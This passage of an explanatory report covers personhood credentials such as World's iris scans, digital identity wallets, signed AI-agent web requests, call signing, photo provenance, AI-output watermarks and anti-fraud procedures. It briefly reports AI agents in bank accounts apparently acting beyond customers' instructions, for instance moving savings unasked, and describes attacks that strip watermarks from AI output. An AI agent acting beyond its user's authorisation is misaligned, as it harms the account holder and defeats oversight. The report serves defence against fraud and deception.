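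World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. The total was 16.9 million at the end of September 2025, according to Eightco (2025), a company that holds a large amount of World's currency, and about 17.9 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Growth therefore fell from roughly 800,000 people a month to about 150,000. In July 2026, Eightco (2026) reported more than 18 million people verified by an Orb, more than 39 million who had "joined" the network, and more than 475 million proofs since the launch three years earlier. If verified people made all of those proofs, they averaged about 26 each, or fewer than one a month, and some of the proofs were presumably for collecting World's currency.

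World is now relying on other companies to give people a reason to enrol:

- Tinder is extending a pilot from Japan to the United States, and gives verified users a badge and five free profile promotions.
- DocuSign is testing World ID as evidence that a human is behind a signature.
- Zoom's business customers have been able to use it since 18 October to check that participants are not deepfakes.
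- A "Concert Kit" lets artists reserve tickets for verified people.

These partnerships are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. Torpey points out that Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's crypto arm, both linked to the first firms lined up for the Zoom feature, had bought WLD. World's separate identity app is available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

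Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data and obtains consent. Spain's data protection agency halted its scans in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop two months later. In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator, which leads the EU's oversight of World, ordered it to provide a proper way to delete data. Brazil barred it from paying for scans in January 2025, reasoning that payment interferes with free consent, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Biometric Update reported that summer that World had paused scanning in Germany and might be ordered to stop in the Philippines. The Philippine regulator issued that order in October.

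Using a face instead of an iris does not avoid these disputes. Spain's regulator fined the British identity company Yoti €950,000 over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Yoti stopped offering its app to new Spanish users, though an appeal could reverse that.

### Lending, selling and coercion

A valid proof shows that a person once enrolled, and that someone or something now has that person's secret. It does not show that a person is acting now, let alone the person who enrolled. A friend, a buyer or an AI agent with access to the phone that stores the secret can produce the same proof.

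Some people sell access to their credentials. Chinese media reported in 2023 that dealers were offering verified World IDs for $30 or less, and DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people at World's scanning stations. A 2024 study by Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman examined Idena, a system whose members all solve puzzles at the same moment to show that they are separate people. It estimated that by 2022 roughly two dozen operators controlled about 40% of the accounts, many of which had real people behind them.

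A credential limit still raises the price of an attack. Someone who pays $30 for a credential can open only one account per site with it, so the account that sells for $5 in earlier examples no longer pays. But a credential works at many sites. If *P* is its price and *V*₁ to *V*ₖ are the values of an account at each of *k* sites, buying one pays when

$$P < V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_k$$

At $5 a site, the buyer of a $30 credential profits from the seventh site onwards. Wider acceptance therefore makes a credential more attractive to steal or rent, as well as more useful to honest people. Adler and colleagues argue, among other replies, that prices should rise as holders realise what they would be giving up. Supply is still a concern, because if 1% of World's verified users were willing to rent out their credentials, attackers would have 180,000 of them. Only 52, costing $1,560, would have been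 enough to change the leader in any of the national polls that Westwood examined.

Easy cancellation also discourages people from buying credentials, because a seller could take the money and then cancel. However, a holder who can easily replace a credential can escape bans. Issuers can instead require holders to confirm their identity periodically, but that brings back the face match and the liveness test, with their weaknesses. A service that needs to know the right person is present at that moment must run such a check itself. World's October tools for banks combine its credential with a liveness check, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

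Coercion is worse than sale because an abusive partner or employer can hold the victim's phone, and the victim may be unable to cancel anything. Electronic voting researchers, including Louis-Henri Merino and Ford, have designed a booth that issues real and fake credentials that look identical, so a voter can hand over a fake one. A personhood issuer could copy the idea, but services would have to appear to accept the fakes while ignoring whatever came from them, which is practical for a vote but difficult for a bank account or a dating profile.

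Personhood credentials are better at limiting the scale of deception than at guaranteeing honesty. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating fraudster who hands one verified profile to an AI. The fraudster can still deceive people, but with one profile instead of hundreds, and loses it once the site detects the fraud.

### Issuers who invent people

An issuer can cheat on a much larger scale than any holder by adding secrets of its own to the list. Outsiders cannot tell whether an entry belongs to a real person, because the system hides who owns each entry. They can count the entries, which would expose a country that issued more credentials than it has residents. But an issuer with 5 million genuine entries could add 100,000 invented ones without looking suspicious.

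An auditor could pick entries at random and ask the issuer for evidence of the person behind each one. If 2% of entries were fake, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the issuer would need to have kept some evidence, which privacy rules discourage. A document-based issuer is easier to audit, since it can show its record of used document numbers, and the government can confirm that those documents exist. For scanners like the Orb, the auditor also has to trust the hardware. Adler and colleagues note that publishing a device's design helps, but does not prove that a particular unit is free of a backdoor.

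Relying on several issuers limits the damage a bad one can do. Adler and colleagues favour it for that reason and because a single issuer would lock out anyone who distrusts it or whom it refuses. With three issuers, a determined person can have three accounts at a site that accepts them all, which is tolerable if the threat is someone with 10,000 accounts.

### Proving one fact

Many services need to verify a single fact about a person, not that the person is unique. A shop that sells wine needs to know that the customer is over 18, but not the name, address and date of birth on their driving licence. A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds digitally signed versions of such documents and can reveal one fact at a time.

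The usual method relies on salted hashes. For each fact on the licence, the issuer picks a random number *r*, called a salt, and computes

$$d_i = H(r_i, \text{name of fact}_i, \text{value}_i)$$

The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives the holder the list, the signature and all the salts. To buy wine, the holder's phone sends the signed list along with a single fact and its salt:

| Fact | What the issuer signs | What the shop gets |
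|---|---|---|
| Name: Ana Ruiz | Hash 1 | Hash 1 |
| Born: 14 May 1990 | Hash 2 | Hash 2 |
| Over 18: yes | Hash 3 | Hash 3, "over 18: yes" and its salt |

The shop hashes the fact with its salt, finds the result on the list and checks the signature. Without salts, the shop could uncover the hidden facts by guessing. For example, a birthday is one of about 40,000 dates, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. The licence must contain a separate "over 18" entry, because the shop cannot work out an age from the hash of a birthday. The issuer usually also signs the phone's public key. The phone then answers a fresh challenge with the matching secret key, much as it does with a passkey, so a copied licence is useless by itself.

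This method hides facts but does not make the holder anonymous. The hashes and the signature are the same every time, so two shops that compare records can see that they served the same customer. The issuer can fix this by giving the phone a batch of single-use licences, each with new salts and a new key. Shops can then no longer link the licences to each other, but the issuer still could if a shop handed over its records.

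Zero-knowledge proofs close that gap. The phone proves that it has a licence with a valid signature and an "over 18: yes" entry, without sending the signature or the hashes. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat at Google showed in 2024 that this works with the signatures governments already use, and that a phone can produce a proof for a standard mobile licence in about 1.2 seconds. Until then, most proposals required new kinds of signature that phones' security chips do not support. McConvey (2026) reports in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that World has also released an open-source toolkit for such proofs, including age checks.

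Perfect privacy makes credentials easier to lend. If nothing connects one proof of age with the next, an adult could approve sign-ups for a thousand children and no site could detect it. Giving each user a fixed pseudonym for each site would expose this, since the same pseudonym would appear a thousand times. But the site could then recognise returning visitors, which some people would reasonably not want a pornographic site to do. A compromise is to let the phone make only a limited number of proofs a day.

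### Wallets and age checks at the end of 2026

EU law requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline. On 2 December, Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official responsible for digital policy, said that practically no country would meet it. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements and that Latvia has not finished its own regulations and procurement.

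The delay may give the designers time to settle how private the wallet will be. The first technical specifications used salted hashes. In 2024 a group of cryptographers told the Commission that this did not provide the privacy the law promises, because issuers and services could combine their records. The new doubts about P-256 are another reason to revise the design, since wallets and mobile licences commonly use that curve for signatures. An attacker who recovered an issuer's key could forge any number of licences.

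In the United States, more than a dozen states had issued mobile driving licences by the end of 2025, and airport security accepts many of them. The international standard for these licences, ISO/IEC 18013-5, also uses salted hashes.

Laws requiring age checks have advanced faster than the wallets that could do those checks privately. Since July 2025, British law has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025. The US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography in June 2025, and many other states have similar laws. But in August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down parts of a bill to restrict social media for children under 15, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

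Sites that must check ages before wallets arrive mostly use face-based age estimates, bank or card records, and photos of identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review age disputes. If those users had instead used a wallet that confirmed only that they were over 18, the contractor would have had no ID photos for attackers to steal.

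### Whom people would trust

For the most detailed study of what users want, *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025), Ide and Sharma interviewed only 23 people, nearly all in the US or Europe, in October 2024. They showed participants a short video about personhood credentials and asked about six uses, from banking to social media.

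Participants trusted governments most as issuers overall, followed by non-profit organisations, and unsupervised private companies were the least popular. Most preferred to enrol with a government document, except for social media and AI chatbots. One objected that a government credential for social media would add surveillance. Some considered an iris scan less revealing than a face scan, because street cameras can recognise faces. Others distrusted World's iris scan because they couldn't tell what the company kept, and preferred email because they knew its risks.

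After the video, participants could describe what a credential was for, but some still misunderstood what it discloses. One worried that showing it to an employer might reveal a criminal record, which a personhood credential cannot do. Another proposed that several companies hold synchronised copies of everyone's information so that each could watch the others for misuse, which would give thieves more places to steal it from.

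Participants were also unusually well educated, with 87% holding a degree and 65% having a background in technology, so the general public would probably find the idea harder to follow. A bigger limitation is that some of the examples, namely a bank, a hospital, a tax office and an employer running a background check, all need to know who someone is, so the answers for those uses reflect views on identity checks more than on personhood credentials. Social media and chatbots are the better test, and participants were least keen on involving the government in those uses.

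### Anonymity and people without papers

Reluctance to use these credentials is reasonable. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may speak less freely if they fear that a credential ties their posts to their name, even when it doesn't. Readers may also start to dismiss anyone who posts without one, and a hostile government could silence critics by refusing to enrol them. Adler and colleagues reply that without these credentials, sites under pressure from AI accounts may demand passports, which would be far worse for anonymity.

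Whether that reply succeeds depends on what a site would do without the credential. A credential that reveals only one fact is a clear gain where a site already asks for a document, as many do for age checks, but it adds a barrier and a new organisation to trust where a site now asks for nothing. If proof is cheap, sites could also start asking for it when they don't need to. A bar rarely checks the age of a customer with grey hair, but a website could check everyone at no cost. According to Fortune (2026), opting out of systems like World's may become difficult in parts of the digital economy.

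Legislators and courts can restrict services from requiring a particular credential. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that banks could not require Aadhaar for opening an account. The EU wallet is voluntary, and the law forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. Australia's age-check law does not let platforms make a government document the only option.

People without documents or a recent phone depend on such alternatives. Adler and colleagues suggest that services keep their basic functions open to everyone and use credentials for extras, such as a verified badge or a higher posting limit. For example, a forum could let unverified accounts read and post a few times a day. Bots would use the same allowance, so the forum would still need its other defences against them. It would also have to set the allowance low enough that 10,000 unverified accounts could not drown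 out everyone else.

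## Signatures on AI agents, phone calls and recordings

A personhood credential lets people prove they are human. Agent operators, phone companies and camera makers attach digital signatures to requests, calls and pictures. The receiver checks the signature instead of judging whether what arrives seems human.

| Item | Signer | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
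| An agent's web request | The company that runs the agent | Which operator's key signed it | Who sent the agent, and what they allowed |
| A phone call | Usually the caller's phone company | The company vouches for the number | Who is speaking, and whether they are honest |
| A photo or video | A camera, an editing program or an AI service | The file has not changed since signing | Whether the scene or the description is true |

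### Signed web requests

Most bots identify themselves to a website with a line of text that any other program can copy. Some operators also publish lists of their network addresses, but agents often rent space on cloud platforms, where it is hard to tell whose address is whose. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a signature. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is developing it. In the September draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, it works like this:

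1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The agent adds three things to each request: a signature, the details of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the key from that address, keeps a copy for later visits and checks the signature.
4. The website applies its own rules, and can admit, slow down or refuse the agent.

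The signature must cover at least the name of the website and the address of the key. Anyone who observes a request with only this minimum signed can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can tie the signature to one page, but the signature covers the contents of an order form only if the agent adds a hash of them.

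According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A list of welcome agents works well, but a list of banned ones does not, because a banned operator can return under a new address or stop signing.

Websites have good reason to want the list of welcome agents, because a shop might refuse crawlers that collect AI training data but still want to admit its customers' assistants. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52% of the crawler requests the company identified in June were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025.

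The companies that can check signatures outnumber the agents that send them. *Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic* (Hulea, 2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that Amazon, Akamai, Shopify and Vercel had added support by August, and that the first agents on Cloudflare's signed list included ChatGPT's. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), citing findings by the bot-detection company DataDome, reports that Muse began signing around 12 October, but that few of its requests carried a signature by the end of the month. Agents that work inside the customer's own browser may never sign. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services, warns that a service may be unable to tell such agents from the customer.

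### Authorised by whom, and for what

US banks found agents of this kind in their customers' accounts in October. Mills reports that the agents had generally logged in with the customer's permission and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions, and others contacted call centres. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Mills relies largely on unnamed sources and does not say how many cases there were. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

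Even so, the report shows why a bank needs to know more than whether a visitor is human:

| Who is in the account | Password correct? | Human or bot? | Did the customer allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, paying a bill | Yes | Human | Yes |
| An assistant, checking the balance as asked | Yes | Bot | Yes |
| An assistant, moving savings unasked | Yes | Bot | No |
| A thief with a stolen password | Yes | Either | No |

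The last column is the one that matters to the bank. A password can't fill it in, because it lets whoever holds it do everything the customer can. OAuth, a standard that many websites already use, lets the customer grant narrower access. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what the software may do, and the bank gives the software a token that works only for that. The customer can cancel the token without changing the password. Mills reports that most banks allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken.

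Payments need a more specific permission. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds payment authorisation to Web Bot Auth, so that a shop can recognise a registered agent and link it to a customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth, according to Hulea. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records of what the customer asked for. Loosemore recommends that a service check the operator's signature, then whether the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and then the service's own limits. If a customer signs a permission for two concert tickets, at most $120, valid until Friday, an agent that tries to buy four tickets fails the second check, even if its operator is reputable.

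A hijacked agent could still spend the $120 on the wrong concert. The signing key also has to be out of the agent's reach, like the approval prompts discussed earlier. Reyzelman (2026) argues more broadly in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who sent an agent isn't enough to decide whether to let it in.

Websites also struggle to stop abuse by a single customer of a popular agent. One service may act for millions of people, and a site that can identify only the operator has to block all of them or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) described this problem in November. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) explains one remedy, a hashed user ID, which is a scrambled identifier that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The ID protects privacy only if it differs from site to site, like the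 pseudonyms of a personhood credential. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members.

### Tests that admit only agents

Some websites now want to keep people out. Moltbook, for instance, is a social network meant for AI agents, and a person could join by pretending to be one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, proposed a test for such sites in March. It reverses the original CAPTCHA by using a task that is easy for an AI agent but too slow for a person. The visitor reads instructions in ordinary language, works out which web requests to make in which order, and uses information from earlier rounds in later ones. The time limit τ has to satisfy

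$$T_{\text{agent}} \ll \tau \ll T_{\text{human}}$$

where each *T* is the time that kind of visitor needs. A simple script fails for a different reason, because it cannot understand the instructions. Several earlier tests of this type asked for calculations that a ten-line script could do.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on real agents but only simulated people. A person could also have an agent pass the test and then take over the account, much as software can use a hired person to get past a CAPTCHA. Signatures don't solve this either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity.

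### Signed phone numbers

Fraudsters can make a victim's phone display a false number, such as the victim's bank's. US phone companies have to sign calls on their internet-based networks under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), in which the US communications regulator proposes to tighten the system, explains that the company that puts a call on the network signs a record of the caller's number and sends it with the call. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as spam. The record includes one of three levels:

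| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use this number |
| B | It knows its customer but has not verified the number |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad |

An accurate A-level attestation shows only that the caller may use the number, so a fraudster who rents a number and plays a cloned voice can correctly receive one. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that even when calls are signed, people often don't know who is calling.

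Many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls received by users of the company's call-signing software were signed, the highest share it has recorded. Calls with an A made up 33.8%, up from 30.1% in December. Older networks drop the signature when a call crosses them, and TransNexus suspects that some companies choose such routes to hide their identity (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*). The largest carriers signed 85% of the calls between them in 2025, but smaller ones signed only 17.5%, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, which summarises a report by the call-analytics company TNS.

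The levels carry some information. In August, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those with a C. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. The FCC cites Lingo Telecom, which gave an A to 3,978 calls that showed a false number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. It also cites the American Bankers Association, which found an A or a B on more than half of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. Since every call in that sample was fake, the figure does not show how often an A is wrong, but it shows that fraudsters can readily get an A or a B.

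The system has this weakness because each company grades its own paying customers. As of May, the FCC had only proposed forbidding companies from knowingly giving the wrong level and requiring them to vet the companies whose calls they accept. The problem seems concentrated in a few companies, with 25 carrying 80% of the illegal calls in one analysis cited by the FCC. Signatures help here even when the level is false, because they identify the company that vouched for the call.

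### A signed history for a photograph

Provenance means verifiable information about where a message, image or recording came from and how it changed. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It attaches a signed record called a manifest to the file. For a news photograph, the process goes like this:

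1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the model of camera.
2. It computes a hash of the image data and adds that to the facts.
3. It hashes each fact, lists the hashes in a "claim", signs the claim and attaches a certificate for its key.
4. An editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program keeps the old manifest, adds a new one that records the crop, and signs it.
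5. A reader's software recomputes the hashes, checks each signature and looks up the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers.

An AI image generator can also attach a manifest stating that the picture is synthetic. If someone alters the image in a program that does not support the standard, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. If a website discards the manifest when it compresses the image, the reader has nothing to check.

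Most social platforms handled manifests badly when journalists tested them in October 2025. *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its manifest, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put that notice in the description. *Indicator*, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made items across several platforms and found that only about 30% were correctly labeled. The platforms may have improved since.

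A manifest can also be valid but wrong. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not genuinely taken. Even a camera without this flaw will sign a photograph of a staged scene.

### Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot that loses the manifest. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple version for text in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the previous word divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The model leans slightly towards green words. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. If green words make up a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of *T* words contains *G* of them, the test statistic is

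$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With γ at one half, a 200-word text written by a person should contain about 100 green words. If it contains 130, *z* is 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word text, the same proportion (13 green words) would happen by chance about one time in eight. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short messages, but unlike with the AI-text detectors described earlier, the tester can calculate their false accusation rate in advance.

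Google uses a related method, SynthID, for text and also marks AI images, audio and video. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers similarly in a test of about 20 million Gemini responses. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that OpenAI had built a text watermark but held it back, partly because nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users surveyed said it would put them off.

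Watermarks survive ordinary handling better than deliberate removal. In a second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase marked text, and the detector still found the mark after processing about 800 words and word fragments on average, with the false alarm rate set at one in 100,000. For images, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary distortions removed at most 3% of the marks from one resilient scheme, while an attack using generative AI removed 93–99%. Watermarks can therefore label output from people who are not trying to hide its origin, but only if the model's operator adds them.

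### Labelling duties at the end of 2026

Several governments now require labels:

| Place | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden data on AI content, which platforms must look for |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Providers disclose that generative AI made the output |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Platforms label synthetic audio and video |
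| European Union | 2 August 2026 | Generators mark their output in machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes disclose them |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Generators with over a million monthly users put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |

A deal that EU legislators reached in May 2026 gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. South Korea has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. California's law does not cover text.

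*Missing the Mark*, a 2025 study by Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that only 38% of 50 widely used image generators marked their output adequately. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data in a file and will bar them from knowingly stripping it out, which addresses the failure that journalists found on social platforms. None of these laws will stop a fraudster who ignores them and runs an openly available model on a private computer.

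### How much a missing signature proves

People may start to distrust anything unsigned, but most honest material is unsigned too. Suppose a share *b* of all items are fake, honest sources sign a share *u* of theirs, and no fake carries a valid signature. Then

$$\Pr(\text{fake} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-u)}$$

If one item in 100 is fake, the results are:

| Honest items that arrive signed | Chance that an unsigned item is fake |
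|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 55% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

Roughly 55% of US calls arrive signed. At that rate, a missing signature only doubles the probability that a call is fake, which is small to begin with, so a bank that blocked unsigned calls would almost always be blocking honest people. In the bankers' sample, fake calls were often signed, which makes a missing signature even less informative.

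US phone companies sign calls with P-256, the elliptic curve that may be weaker than experts had thought, and C2PA also permits it. An attacker who recovered one phone company's key could give calls from any number an A attestation until the company's certificate expired or was revoked. Keys should be easier to change in Web Bot Auth, because websites recognise an operator by its address and the operator can publish a new key there.

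Supporters of signing accept that adoption is partial and argue for completing it. In comments to the FCC, the call-identity company Numeracle wrote that signing has to cover every carrier, device and route, and the phone provider Unified Office wrote that stronger oversight is needed to address false A levels. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight filers who blamed older networks and five who blamed wrongly awarded A levels, and regulators can act on both.

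They also have a good argument that a valid signature is useful long before everyone signs. A website can admit signed agents that it trusts and keep its existing checks for all other visitors. A missing signature can also be informative if a particular source signs everything. If a newspaper signed every photograph it published, and readers' software knew this, an unsigned picture under the newspaper's name would be suspicious even if nobody else signed anything. In the formula, *u* would then be that newspaper's share, which could be close to 100%. But if a platform strips the signature from every picture before it reaches readers, *u* is zero.

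## Procedures that do not depend on spotting a machine

A signature helps only if the sender made one, and most callers, job applicants and email writers don't. Organisations also have older defences that need no signature and don't require anyone to judge whether a voice, face or text is real. They rely on things that a better fake leaves unchanged, such as which phone rings when a clerk dials a number from the files. Some establish one or more of the five claims set out at the start, and others establish none:

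| Procedure | What it relies on | Claim it can establish | How a fraudster can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | A number already on file | This is a particular person, who agrees to this act | Supplying a false number |
| Code word | A shared secret | The caller belongs to a small group | Learning the word |
| Second approver | A separate decision | The organisation agrees to this act | An approver who trusts the first one |
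| Supervised room | Physical presence | A human is present and did the work, and with an identity check, a particular one | A hidden earpiece or a lookalike |
| Waiting period | Time | None | Keeping the victim convinced |
| Fee or cap | Scarce money or attempts | None | Paying, or using other people's names |

### A request to change a bank account

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $400,000 on Friday. On Tuesday its accounts clerk gets an email from the supplier's usual address, asking for payment to a new account. Fraudsters have broken into the supplier's mailbox, as in a training scenario from U.S. Bank. The address and the earlier messages in the thread are genuine, so a detector of fake senders has nothing to find. A careful firm handles the request like this:

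1. The clerk finds the supplier's phone number in the contract file, rings it and asks the usual contact to read out the new account number.
2. A second employee checks where the phone number came from and decides separately whether to accept the change.
3. The firm holds the first payment to any new account for two working days and notifies the supplier at its old contact details.

A cloned voice doesn't help the fraudsters with the first step, because the clerk chose whom to call. They would have to control the supplier's phone line as well as its email, or get a false number into the file beforehand. A firm should therefore treat a supplier's new phone number as warily as new bank details.

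The FBI (2024) advises firms to verify changes of account details through a second channel. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* tells customers never to use a phone number from the message itself. J.P. Morgan warns that numbers found online may also be false, because criminals create fake websites and search results. MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, advice for finance staff, recommends that a second person review every payment and that employees confirm changes to their own bank details, for example in person. Calls to known numbers would probably have exposed the Fideuram and Hong Kong frauds.

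The protection a second approver adds depends on whether that person checks the request independently. Suppose the clerk mistakenly calls a number from the email one time in 20, a second employee working independently misses one bad request in five, and the hold catches half of the rest. Then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of these frauds succeed. If the second employee approves anything the clerk has marked as checked, 2.5% succeed.

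The firm should call back about every change of details, including those that look normal. By the formula used earlier for bot scores, a call is worthwhile when the chance of fraud exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*), where *F* is the cost of the call and *L* is the loss from a successful fraud. If a call takes $10 of staff time and a successful fraud loses $400,000, calling is worthwhile when more than about one request in 40,000 is fraudulent.

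Direct evidence that call-backs reduce losses is hard to collect, because a firm that refuses a fake request has no loss to report. Unlike detectors, call-backs don't get worse as fakes improve.

### Help desks

An attacker who can't get past a passkey can phone the IT help desk and ask it to register a new one. In July 2025 the cleaning-products company Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over a 2023 attack that it said had caused about $380 million in damage. Its complaint quoted calls in which help-desk staff reset passwords without checking who was asking. If the transcripts are complete, the attacker did not need a cloned voice. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow service, which it had performed reasonably.

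In May 2025, after attacks on several retailers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised firms to review how their help desks confirm identity before resetting passwords. Like the clerk, the help desk can call the employee on the number in the personnel file. This fails when the employee has lost the phone, which is a common reason to contact a help desk. The firm can then ask the employee's manager to confirm the request, or have the employee come to an office.

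### Code words

The FBI suggested in December 2024 that families agree on a secret word or phrase, according to PC Gamer's *FBI recommends coming up with a secret word or phrase*. Someone who gets a desperate call in a grandchild's voice can then ask for the word, which an impostor could not have learned from the recordings used to clone the voice.

A code word is a spoken password, so anyone who hears it can reuse it. A passkey avoids this by signing a new challenge each time. A fraudster could first call the grandchild in the grandmother's voice and ask for a reminder of the word. Sharing the word in a family group chat also exposes it to anyone who breaks into one member's account.

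Forgetting is probably a more common problem. These frauds work by causing panic, and someone who believes a grandchild is in jail may not think to ask for the word, or may accept an excuse for not knowing it. A real grandchild in trouble may forget it too. An expert quoted in MPR News' *How to protect yourself from AI scams this holiday season* (2024) therefore advises asking for the word, then hanging up and calling the person's real number anyway. If a family always does this, the word matters mainly when the relative can't answer their own phone. Fraudsters know this and often claim to be calling from a police station or a borrowed phone.

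### Holding a payment

A waiting period gives the victim time to make that call. Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay certain payments by up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The government said it wanted to give banks time to "break the spell" of the fraudster (UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*).

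Speed also matters after a payment. In 2025, the FBI's process for freezing stolen money handled 3,574 domestic frauds and froze $507 million of the $833 million lost, or 61%. The rate for all victims must be lower, because these victims had reported the fraud, many of them probably quickly. In the UK, where transfers arrive almost instantly, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in the scam claims they had to refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

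A three-day delay does little against a fraud that victims take months to discover. Frontier Economics cites a company that represents victims, whose 594 investment-fraud cases suggest that people may take 18 months on average to report the fraud. A customer who is still deceived during the hold would tell the bank that the payment was genuine.

### Making banks repay victims

Holding payments annoys customers, and a bank that doesn't bear the loss has little reason to do it. Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund up to £85,000 a claim to consumers whom a fraudster tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were very careless. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* lists card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency as the main exclusions. The victim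 doesn't have to show whether the fraudster used a deepfake.

PSR (2026), from the regulator that runs the scheme, reports that victims had got back £316 million by March 2026, or 88% of the money in eligible claims. Frontier Economics, which evaluated the scheme for the regulator, gives a lower rate because it includes losses that the scheme excludes. It found that refunds rose from 54% to 65%.

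Frontier Economics estimates that scams over the main instant payment system took £73 million less in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a drop of 21%. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported a rise in scam claims in 2025, but it counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, so its total includes frauds from before the scheme.

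Since the rules applied to every firm at once, there is no unaffected group to compare with. The best evidence that the rules caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this difference would have appeared anyway, because extreme rates tend to move back towards the average. But one firm told the evaluators that the new liability was "the main driver" of its investment in controls, which included holding risky payments.

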